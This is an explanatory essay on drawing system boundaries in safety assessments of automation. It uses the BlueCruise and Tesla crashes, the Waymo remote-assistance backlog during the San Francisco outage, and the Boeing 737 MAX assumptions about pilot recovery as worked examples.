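# Where an automated system begins and ends, and which interaction principles suit which form of automation

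## Systems, boundaries and automation: the terms needed

Automation means that a machine carries out a function that a person did or could do, such as steering a car or inspecting a reactor. Automated systems usually contain people as well as machines, and two fields study how these systems come to cause harm. In safety engineering, engineers look for dangerous states of a system and ways to prevent them. Human factors is the study of how people perform with the equipment they have. Work in both fields depends on an early decision about what counts as part of the system, which might be the machine alone, the machine with its operator, or a whole service with remote staff and maintenance crews.

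A crash in Texas shows how much depends on that decision. On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving mode, was steering and holding the speed. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. The car ahead of the Ford swerved around the Honda, but the Ford neither braked nor steered away, and the collision killed the Honda's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the details in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

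Above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can misidentify a sign or an overpass as a stopped car at long range, and it worried about how sudden, needless braking would affect the surrounding traffic. The car also had automatic emergency braking, which has no such cut-off, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary car at high speed and at night, as in the crash.

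Whether the system failed depends on what "the system" means. The cruise control did what Ford had designed it to do, but the car and driver together failed, because BlueCruise relies on a driver who watches the road and brakes when the car does not, and this driver was probably looking at the navigation display. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and listed the automation's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In a news release on this crash and a similar one in Philadelphia, the NTSB (2026) wrote that the vehicles "failed to stop", which is true of the vehicles but a little misleading about the cruise control.

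The board had faced the same problem before, in a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) quotes Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman: "In this crash, Tesla's system worked as designed". Sumwalt objected that the design suited only limited tasks and places and gave drivers too much freedom to look away.

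### What a system is, and where it stops

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a system as a set of components that act together to achieve a common goal. (STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a hazard analysis method that models a system, including its people, as a set of control loops.) The goal is an important part of this definition. A shoe has parts, but few people would call it a system unless they had some purpose for considering those parts together. People with different purposes also pick out different systems from the same physical things. An airline might see an airport as check-in counters, ramps and taxiways, while a shopkeeper might see it as shops and customers.

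The system boundary separates what an analyst assesses as the system from its environment, which is everything outside the boundary that can affect the system or be affected by it. An interface is a place where something, such as a command, a warning or a physical force, crosses the boundary. With the boundary drawn around the Ford, the interfaces with its driver included the steering wheel, the camera that tracked the driver's gaze, the alerts on the instrument panel and the owner's manual. The manual included a warning that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention that above 65 mph the cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles.

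A system has boundaries in time as well as in space, as Griffor points out in the *Editor's Preface* to a handbook of system safety. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, where one case study concerned underwater robots that inspect the poles of a pier on a battery lasting up to four hours. If the assessment starts when the robots begin to navigate and stops when they surface, it leaves out the people who put them in the water and retrieve them.

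None of these lines has to follow a physical edge. The Eclipse Foundation's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, written for software teams, describes the boundary as an arbitrary construct that may mark only a division of responsibility. A software component's environment can include the processor it runs on, even though both sit in the same box. "Arbitrary" is perhaps too strong, since some boundaries serve an assessment much better than others, and there are tests for choosing among them. But the analyst makes the choice, and two competent analysts can choose different boundaries for the same machine.

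Every system is also part of a larger one. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in coastal Washington state, where car ferries are common, that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry do this, so the rental cars were disabled during the crossing and then blocked the way off. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Someone who assessed only the car would reasonably have passed the device, because it did exactly what its makers intended. The problem appears only when the assessment covers the ferry service with the cars on board.

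### Automation and autonomy

*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) human factors guidance, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function "that was formerly carried out by a human". It makes sense to read "formerly" a little loosely, because a robot that photographs the inside of a radioactive room is automation even if no person ever did that job.

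Autonomy is harder to define, and the sources disagree about it. Abeywickrama and colleagues call a system autonomous if it makes decisions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out "without full, direct human control". In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) similarly begin with systems that can operate independently of human control, and they include London's Docklands Light Railway as an example. They add that newer autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, differ from the railway because they work in complex, changing surroundings towards goals that nobody has fully specified.

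In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, which concerns future warships, Frizell and Weir (2024) define "autonomy" much more strictly. They reserve the term for automation with enough artificial intelligence to adapt to changes around it and to use past experience in later decisions. It must also perform "a complete task in its own right". Cruise control does not qualify, because holding a speed means little apart from the rest of driving. Even a car that could drive anywhere might not qualify. They suggest that if the task is a single journey, such a car is fully automated, whereas full autonomy would mean meeting all of its user's driving needs. The Docklands railway would probably be excluded too, since its trains, as far as McDermid and colleagues describe them, run in a controlled environment and do not learn.

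The complete-task condition is difficult to apply because someone has to define the complete task. Frizell and Weir concede that this is somewhat subjective and may require a boundary that later shifts. If the boundary shifts, a machine could gain or lose its autonomy without changing. The looser definition is also flawed, since "full, direct" control is vague enough that BlueCruise in hands-free mode might count as autonomous. For safety work, this seems the lesser problem, because the looser definition brings a machine under scrutiny as soon as the machine makes decisions that no person directly controls, even if people disagree about the size of the task. The stricter condition remains useful for checking advertised claims of autonomy, because applying it means identifying which parts of the job people still have to do.

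### Hazards, assessments and safety cases

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss, such as a death or an injury, under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because engineers can control whether it happens. The wind is part of the environment because engineers cannot control it, and the same is perhaps true of the location of the nearest city. A release that may harm nobody because the wind is blowing out to sea is still a hazard.

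A hazard in this sense is a state of the system, such as a vehicle not keeping a safe distance from obstacles. A broken part, such as a failed brake, is only a possible cause, and a system can reach a hazardous state with every part intact. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the sensors on them falsely signalled a landing. Engineers expected such noise, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. An analysis that looked only for components that might break would have found little.

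The words "worst-case" also make it hard to leave people out of the system. Suppose an assessor draws the boundary around the car and places the driver in the environment. Read strictly, the definition then requires the car to be safe even when the driver is not looking at the road. BlueCruise could not meet that standard because it needs an attentive driver, and Ford added a camera to check for one. That dependence is a good reason to put the driver inside the boundary.

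A safety assessment is the work of finding a system's hazards, tracing how they could come about, and judging whether the measures against them are good enough. Its result often takes the form of a safety case, which McDermid and colleagues describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. They give the example of a humanoid robot that helps residents in a retirement home. A physically identical robot might work in a factory, but it would face different hazards there and need different precautions. A safety case for the robot in the home therefore does not transfer to the factory. ("Assurance case" is the broader term, for arguments that may concern security or some other property instead.)

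### The people in and around the system

Six roles cover most of the people who matter to an assessment.

| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Performs a function directly, perhaps with some help from automation | A driver steering by hand |
| Supervisor | Watches the automation perform a function and steps in when necessary | A driver using BlueCruise |
| Standby | Attends to other things, but must take over when the automation reaches its limits | A sailor who takes back an automated function after battle damage |
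| Remote helper | Assists, from a distance, a machine that otherwise runs itself | Someone at a ground station who overrides a firefighting drone |
| Maintainer | Inspects, repairs and updates the equipment | A technician who replaces a faulty sensor |
| Bystander | Has no job in the system, but can suffer harm from it or get in its way | A trespasser in the path of a railway inspection robot |

These are roles, not job titles, and a person can switch between them in a moment. The Ford's driver was an operator until BlueCruise took over the steering and speed, and then became a supervisor. Whole organisations make the same change, sometimes without noticing. Frizell and Weir sketch a team in which each member controls one subtask. The designers then automate two of the subtasks and leave one person to monitor both. The crew is smaller, but that person has also moved from doing a job to watching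 two machines do it, and people are bad at watching for long periods.

Standby staff can become even more removed from the system if designers add automatic recovery to deal with breakdowns. People then step in only after the recovery has failed as well, so they arrive later, with more damage to deal with and less idea of how it happened. Frizell and Weir call this making the human the third line of defence, and doubt that a person in that position can often rescue the situation.

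Maintainers are easy to forget because they are rarely present when the machine is running. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, says designers of automation should support the performance of users and of other personnel whom it affects, directly or indirectly, including those who maintain it. Bystanders get the least from any interface. The person in the stationary Honda, for example, had no screen, no manual and no way to communicate anything to the Ford.

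### Why the boundary comes first

The form of automation means which functions the machine performs, how far it performs them, in which modes, and who can change the division of work. For BlueCruise, the functions are steering and speed control. One mode requires hands on the wheel, and the other is hands-free but works only on certain mapped highways and up to 80 mph. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the system switches to the hands-on mode, so the division of work can change without the driver asking for it. Numbered scales, such as SAE International's scale for road vehicles, shorten such descriptions but lose some of this detail.

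An interaction principle is a general requirement on how people and automation inform, direct and rely on each other. Two examples from the FAA guidance are that automation should keep its user informed of its operating mode and intent, and that it should allow the user to override it manually.

To apply principles like these, we need to know whom they are for, and the system boundary determines that. *Defining system scope*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, warns that the assurance process will not consider anything outside the system definition, and that responsibility for assuring it then lies elsewhere. Sometimes nobody takes on that responsibility.

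BlueCruise's gaze camera, for example, set off an alert when the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, and a brief glance forward restarted the count. An assessor who draws the boundary around the car would judge that the timer works. If the boundary also includes the driver, the assessor has to ask whether the timer keeps the driver's attention on the road. The NTSB found that it did not do so effectively, because the driver in San Antonio had repeatedly looked away with only minimal glances back at the road. Frizell and Weir warn more generally that a boundary drawn too narrowly can hide the need for an engaged, experienced and practised operator.

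## How to decide where an automated system begins and ends

Safety engineers have many warnings about badly drawn system boundaries but little guidance on how to draw good ones. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's guidance lists defining the boundary as an objective, but its entry for practical advice reads "To be determined". Others have proposed tests for what belongs in a system, and an assessor can combine these tests into a procedure.

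1. State the purpose of the system and the losses that the assessment should help to prevent.
2. List everyone and everything that the task needs in normal, degraded and emergency operation.
3. Ask four things about each item: whether the complete task needs it, whether the designers can control it, whether it matters to staying in control and can itself be controlled, and who answers for its safety.
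4. Sort each item as inside the system, outside but coordinated with it, or context. Context covers things such as the weather, which the company can only watch and prepare for.
5. Write down what the assessment assumes at each interface, and return to the earlier steps when an assumption proves false.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless taxis in one city. When a car's software cannot decide how to proceed, it asks a remote helper, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The car still does its own steering and braking. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected answers from seven American companies, most of which described roughly this arrangement. Tesla is an exception, since its remote staff can also drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph.

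### Purpose and losses

The purpose of the service is to carry passengers around the city without a driver. To find the losses, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise analysts to list everyone with a stake in the system, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. Riders value arriving unhurt, so injury to a rider is a loss. The fire department also has a stake, because its crews share the streets with the taxis. The losses should therefore include harm to a person whom an ambulance reaches late.

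A car that stops whenever its software is unsure looks very safe if the assessment counts only collisions, but once delays to ambulances count too, the same car can be dangerous just by standing in a junction. The hazard is then something like "taxis stand where they block traffic or emergency vehicles". This describes the whole fleet, so an assessor who started from the parts of one car would have little reason to list it.

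### What the task needs on good days and bad ones

A taxi, like the underwater robots that people have to launch and retrieve, depends on work done before and after it runs, such as cleaning and charging. So even on an ordinary day, the list includes cleaners, technicians, chargers and depots as well as the cars, helpers, mobile network and traffic signals.

More people become involved when something goes wrong. Waymo, the leading American provider, has a special response team that deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Only this team, not the ordinary remote helpers, could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Riders in a stranded car also need someone to talk to. When staff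 at California's regulator asked Waymo for more information in 2026, its reply covered procedures for rider safety during disruptions (CPUC, 2026). An emergency also involves fire crews, police officers and 911 dispatchers.

An assessor can shorten the list. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, suggests leaving out special operations such as maintenance and restarts, or analysing them separately, provided the analysts decide this consciously, with advice from people who know the system. It also helps to record the decision. This is sensible for a first analysis, but for the taxi service it would be a mistake to leave out emergencies, because that is when the cars, the helpers and the fire crews are most likely to get in each other's way.

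### Four tests for what belongs inside

Frizell and Weir want the boundary to include a whole meaningful task. If the task is to take a passenger from door to door, the remote helpers belong inside, because the car cannot finish some trips without them. This test is good for finding people whom the product's description leaves out. Its weakness, as with their definition of autonomy, is that the answer depends on which task the assessor chooses. Choosing an evening's service instead of a single trip would add the depot, and choosing "moving people around the city" would add the traffic signals and perhaps the police.

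Leveson and Thomas consider a boundary most useful when it includes the parts that the system's designers have some control over. Engineers can only remove or reduce hazards they can influence, so this boundary leads to requirements that somebody can carry out. However, it can be hard to decide who counts as a designer. The engineers who write the driving software may have no say in how many helpers work on a Saturday evening, so the helpers are outside the system if only those engineers count, but inside it if the company does. The company seems the better choice because it can change both the software and the staffing.

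Erik Hollnagel and David Woods focus on control while the system is running. They originated a field that treats people and their machines as one unit, a "joint cognitive system". University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* explains that a cognitive system is one that can control what it does. Under Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 test, an item belongs inside the system if it matters to the joint system's ability to stay in control and the joint system can control it. A reserve of helpers whom a shift manager can call in passes. The power supply to the traffic signals fails because the company cannot control it. An assessor may then forget an item left outside the boundary, even if it matters a great deal in a crisis. Assessors also have some freedom in applying the test. *Work with technology*, a chapter on such joint systems, calls the decision of how much to include "entirely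 pragmatic".

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy warns that responsibility for items outside the system lies elsewhere, so assessors can also test a boundary by asking who has accepted responsibility for each outside item. If nobody has, the assessor should bring the item inside or find someone who will take it on. This catches items that everyone assumed were someone else's job. But recording who is responsible does not prove that anyone has done the work, and a company could make its system look safer by assigning the difficult parts to others. The Centre also wants assessors to decide whether to treat interacting systems as independent or as one larger system, which for the taxi company means deciding whether it runs 1,000 systems or one.

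| Item | Does the task need it? | Can the designers control it? | Does it matter to staying in control, and can the service control it? | Who answers for its safety? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote helpers | Yes, on some trips | Yes, if "designers" means the company | Yes to both | The company | Inside |
| Other cars in the fleet | Not for a single trip | Yes | Yes to both | The company | Inside |
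| Depots and chargers | Not for a single trip, but for a day's service | Yes | Yes, and mostly yes | The company | Inside |
| Mobile network | Yes, whenever a car needs help | No | Yes, but the service cannot control it | The network operators | Outside, coordinated |
| Fire crews and dispatchers | In emergencies | No | Yes, but the service cannot control them | The city | Outside, coordinated |
| Weather | Every trip meets it | No | Yes, but nobody can control it | Nobody | Context |

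The tests give the same result for the helpers as long as the company applies them. They give different results for the mobile network, which the cars need but which neither the designers nor the shift managers control. "Outside but coordinated" is meant for cases like this. The company cannot run the network, but it can buy service from two carriers and ask how long their masts keep working without mains power.

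When the tests disagree, it seems best to start from the complete task, since leaving out something the service depends on is usually a worse mistake than including too much. The two tests about control then help to decide whether a needed item belongs inside the system or outside it, as something to coordinate with. Finally, it helps to check who is responsible for whatever remains outside.

### Why the fleet belongs inside

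The other cars are the least obvious entry in the table, because a single trip does not need them. They belong there because all the cars share the same helpers. Simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose each car requests help once every two hours on an ordinary day, and a helper spends 30 seconds on each request. The 1,000 cars then send 500 requests an hour, which take 15,000 seconds of work. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so about 4 helpers are busy on average. Requests sometimes bunch together, so the company would want more than 4 people on duty. With 10, hardly any car would have to wait.

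Suppose a citywide power cut turns off the traffic signals, and each car then needs help every five minutes. That makes 12,000 requests an hour, which by the same calculation would keep 100 helpers busy. The 10 on duty can handle 20 requests a minute, so they need 50 minutes to help every car once. If a car drives for five minutes between requests, it then stands still for about 45 minutes, so about 900 of the 1,000 cars are stopped at any moment.

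An assessor who draws the boundary around one car would miss the long waits, because they come entirely from the other cars in the queue. Assessed alone, a car that needs 30 seconds of help after every five minutes of driving would appear to be moving about 90% of the time, which sounds tolerable. Multiplying the result for one car by 1,000 would not reveal the waits either, because the power cut makes all the cars need help at once.

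### The San Francisco outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog. The company had set up the confirmations during its early deployment, when they were reasonable for a small fleet, but they became a problem as the fleet grew, and it was now changing them to suit its current scale.

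Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that signals began to fail around noon. Requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Several accounts, including one from the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), mistakenly reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco (2026) that the number of cars was just over 800, so some stopped more than once.

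Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said it did not look like a software failure in the cars. His diagnosis fits the arithmetic, and no one could have reached it by assessing a single car.

A simple shortage of helpers may not be the full explanation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) disclosed two months after the outage that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 7,000 crossings had led to requests within a single hour, and each request had taken 30 seconds, they would have kept 58 people busy, fewer than 70. The requests may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, cars may have asked for help with other things, or fewer people may have been on duty in December.

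In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that poor management of the queue of requests was another cause. Smith has seen companies in this industry do this, and it can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. In San Francisco some robotaxis were also blocking others, so the order in which helpers dealt with them may have mattered. A company that treats each car as independent would find it hard to choose a good order.

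To settle this, we would need to know how often the cars ask for help. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office.

### The assumptions at each interface

Assessors make assumptions about anything outside the boundary. For the taxi company, these might include that the mobile network works, that the cars can return to a depot, and that fire crews can reach the company by phone. The events in San Francisco cast doubt on all three.

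The outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much the networks contributed. Waymo also says there that it began returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. A single power cut can therefore increase the demand for help, weaken the connection to the helpers and disrupt the places where the cars would otherwise go. An assessor who separately judges the assumptions that helpers, connections and destinations will be available will probably be too optimistic.

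The phone line for emergency services did worse. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city received most of its reports about the cars between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, so an assessment that ended with the suspension would have missed the worst part.

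Dispatchers had already called the hotline five times without an effective response during another emergency in June 2025. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a California law requires operators to have, by July 1, 2026, a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

Firefighters and police officers also ended up doing part of Waymo's work. SFMTA counts at least four incidents in which first responders moved a stalled car, while Waymo knew of two. According to SFCTA, city officials and the company later agreed that they were relying too much on first responders for this. It would have been useful to ask in advance who answers for each item, because someone would have had to say whose job it was to clear the road.

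Even inside the boundary, one part of the system may depend on an assumption about another. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its cars can reject a remote helper's suggestion, but this ability does not always protect against bad advice. The office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper.

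It helps to write each assumption so that somebody can check it. "Emergency services can contact us" is too vague. The company can rehearse a specific version, such as "A person answers the emergency line within 30 seconds, even when 200 cars are waiting for help." This version also exposes the assumption that the same few people can both answer the line and help the cars.

### Why nobody can list the whole context

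After the outage, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as having a blackout. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that on July 4, 2026, dozens of its cars stalled in the gridlock after a fireworks show in San Francisco, and several ran out of battery. Handling dark signals better may not have helped with either problem. In a letter that month, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars on the road* (2026), a federal regulator objected to treating emergency scenes as rare "edge cases".

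In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins explain why surprises like this are so hard to rule out. Any safety case depends on a defined setting. With most traditional machines, engineers trust a person to notice and deal with whatever the engineers did not foresee. An autonomous system may have no such person, so engineers need to understand the dangerous situations before it starts work. They must define what Osborne and Hawkins call the context of safe operation, which consists of what the system can do by itself, the surroundings in which it operates, and the scenarios it may go through.

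In an open world, a complete definition may be impossible in practice. An analyst could describe every object by type, size, colour and texture, and every person by height and clothing, all in different kinds of light and weather. The list would never end, and most entries would not affect safety, but early in a project the analyst cannot tell which ones would.

Osborne and Hawkins recommend starting with a rough description and adding detail only when the design or the safety analysis shows that it matters. They tried this on a robot that delivers packages in an office. At first they described its surroundings as rooms, corridors, furniture and so on. Once they had chosen the sensors, they found three objects that were difficult to detect: a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container. No single sensor could detect all three in every kind of light, so they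 added these objects and the lighting to the description. They could leave out the colour of the walls until someone found a reason to include it.

Osborne and Hawkins take a similar approach to monitoring a system in operation. Rain matters because it can cover a sensor or make the ground slippery, so they would check the sensor and the grip directly instead of forecasting rain. The taxi company could watch how many of its cars are standing still and how long they have waited for help. Those numbers would rise in a power cut or after a fireworks show, and also in an emergency that nobody has thought of. Osborne and Hawkins have demonstrated their method on only one robot and say that it needs more validation, but the argument for it seems strong wherever nobody can make a full list.

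This also means the boundary needs revisiting. SFMTA asks each company for emergency plans that suit the size of its fleet, with updates when the fleet or its service area grows. It would be sensible to review the boundary and its assumptions at the same times, since 10 helpers may be plenty for 100 cars but far too few for 1,000.

### Legal responsibility is a separate boundary

Counting the remote helpers as part of the system does not determine who is legally responsible for them. An assessor draws a boundary to find out how harm could happen, while lawmakers draw one to decide who must answer for it, so the two boundaries can differ.

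The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, creates new legal roles. An authorised self-driving entity, which would often be the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that a vehicle continues to drive itself safely and lawfully. A licensed no-user-in-charge operator deals with problems during journeys in which nobody on board is in charge. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving. This person generally has immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but keeps other duties, such as insuring the vehicle. A driverless taxi carries only passengers and has no user-in-charge.

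Most of the Act needs further regulations before it takes effect. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, and to allow small pilots of taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. On that timetable, no company will hold either of the two corporate roles until 2027.

The Act treats a vehicle as travelling autonomously if no person is controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Someone who only responds to requests probably does not count as monitoring it. A taxi that cannot finish some trips without help could therefore be self-driving in law, even though it would fail Frizell and Weir's complete-task test.

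In the imaginary power cut, the Act would also divide responsibility between two roles. The self-driving entity would be mainly responsible for how readily a car stops and asks for help, and the operator mainly for how many helpers are on duty. One company may hold both roles, but if two companies hold them, each could judge its own part reasonable, the entity because its cars are cautious and the operator because it has enough staff for an ordinary day. The cars' caution and the staffing level together cause the jam, so the safety assessor should keep both companies inside one boundary even though the law holds them responsible for different things.

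## How the choice of boundary changes the result of a safety assessment

If an assumption about something outside the system boundary is wrong, an assessor can do everything else correctly and still reach the wrong result, because no later step checks that assumption.

The assumption that matters most is often that a person will notice when the automation fails and correct the problem. ISO 26262, one of the car industry's main safety standards, includes this assumption. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that engineers using the standard decide how much to do about a hazard based on three factors: how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation, and how controllable the situation is. The engineers therefore have to do less if a driver can easily control the car, which makes sense only if real drivers do control it.

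### What an assumed recovery rate does to the result

Suppose a person supervises automation that fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) Harm follows only when the person does not recover from the failure, so

rate of harm = rate of dangerous failures × (1 − recovery rate).

If people recover from 99% of the failures, the other 1% lead to harm, so harm occurs once in 1,000,000 hours. If people recover from only 60%, harm occurs once in 25,000 hours, or 40 times as often.

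| Recovery rate | Failures that lead to harm | Average time between harmful events |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 hours |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 100,000 hours |
| 60% | 4 in 10 | 25,000 hours |
| 0% | All | 10,000 hours |

The machine is the same in every row. To make up for a drop in the recovery rate from 99% to 60% by engineering alone, the designers would have to reduce dangerous failures to one in 400,000 hours. Small errors also matter near the top of the table, since a recovery rate of 98% instead of 99% doubles the harm. Even if an assessor spends months measuring how often the automation fails, guessing how often people recover could make the result imprecise.

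### Why the recovery rate depends on the failure

The recovery rate in this formula is the share of the automation's actual failures from which people recover. This can be very different from how well people perform in general, because many of the cases where automation fails are hard for people too. Automation tends to fail in hard cases, such as bad weather or contradictory sensor readings, partly because designers fix the easy failures first.

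Suppose half of the 100 dangerous failures in a million hours happen in plain conditions and half in confusing ones, and people recover from 99% of the first group but only 20% of the second. About 40 failures then lead to harm, almost all of them in confusing conditions. The overall recovery rate is just under 60%, but a test that included only failures in plain conditions would have measured it as 99%.

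Now suppose the designers improve the automation and remove 90% of the plain failures. That leaves 55 failures, 45% fewer than before, but about 40 of them still lead to harm because the confusing failures remain. The recovery rate has dropped to 27%, although the people are as good as before. An assessor using the old rate of nearly 60% would expect about 22 harmful events, little more than half the true number. Somebody therefore needs to measure the recovery rate again when the automation changes.

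### The Boeing 737 MAX

The assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on such an assumption. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

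On October 29, 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

Boeing had considered the hazard that MCAS would act when it should not, and classed it in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, act immediately to reduce the force on the controls, and follow a procedure they had memorised. Boeing also followed FAA guidance that the crew would respond within 3 seconds, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*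 (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash.

CBS News, covering a congressional investigation, puts the assumed time at about four seconds, perhaps because that figure includes a second for noticing the problem. It also reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic".

The "major" rating meant that Boeing did not have to analyse the failure in as much depth. KNKT points out that Boeing did no fault tree analysis for it, which would have traced the combinations of failures that could set off MCAS. The rating also made it acceptable to rely on one sensor. About 250 of the aircraft were in service at the time of the first crash. Assuming 2,000 flight hours each and two sensors per aircraft, the investigators estimated one sensor failure in 1,000,000 hours. A "major" condition may occur up to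 once in 100,000 hours, so the sensor met that limit. The limit for a "hazardous" condition is once in 10 million hours, and the sensor failed ten times too often to meet it. One failure is too little data for a reliable rate, but the calculation shows that relying on one sensor was acceptable only if pilots responded as Boeing assumed.

MCAS also became more powerful during development. At first it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a physical maximum of 4.2 degrees nose-down. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the physical maximum. Boeing reviewed the hazard and kept the "major" rating. The Indonesian report contains two incompatible accounts of this review. In one, Boeing evaluated the full low-speed movement in a simulator and rated it "minor". In the other, the simulator tests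 never went beyond 0.6 degrees. Boeing also did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change.

The simulator tests were also weak because Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it without simulating a cause. In the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing had not evaluated how all these signals together would affect the pilots. In effect, Boeing drew the boundary of the tests around the stabiliser's movement and left out the sensor fault's other effects. The fault that activated MCAS also made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening, so a recovery rate measured without the other warnings would have been of little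 use.

The actual response times show how hard it is to define a response. When MCAS first acted on the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled back on the control column in less than 2 seconds, well within the assumed time. MCAS still moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds in all before the captain used the electric switch that moves it back. Boeing had considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because it assumed pilots would fully correct each one. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. According to KNKT, they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to turn off the stabiliser's motor, and then landed safely.

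After the first crash, the FAA told pilots to turn off the motor in this situation. According to Representative Peter DeFazio, as reported in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the agency concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the instruction and react within 10 seconds. The agency also projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if nobody corrected the problem. Even a high recovery rate can allow many deaths when a large fleet flies for decades.

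The flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew turned off the stabiliser motor. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. They then seem to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS activated again. One crash is consistent with a recovery rate of 99%, but this one shows that a crew can know the procedure, start it and still not recover.

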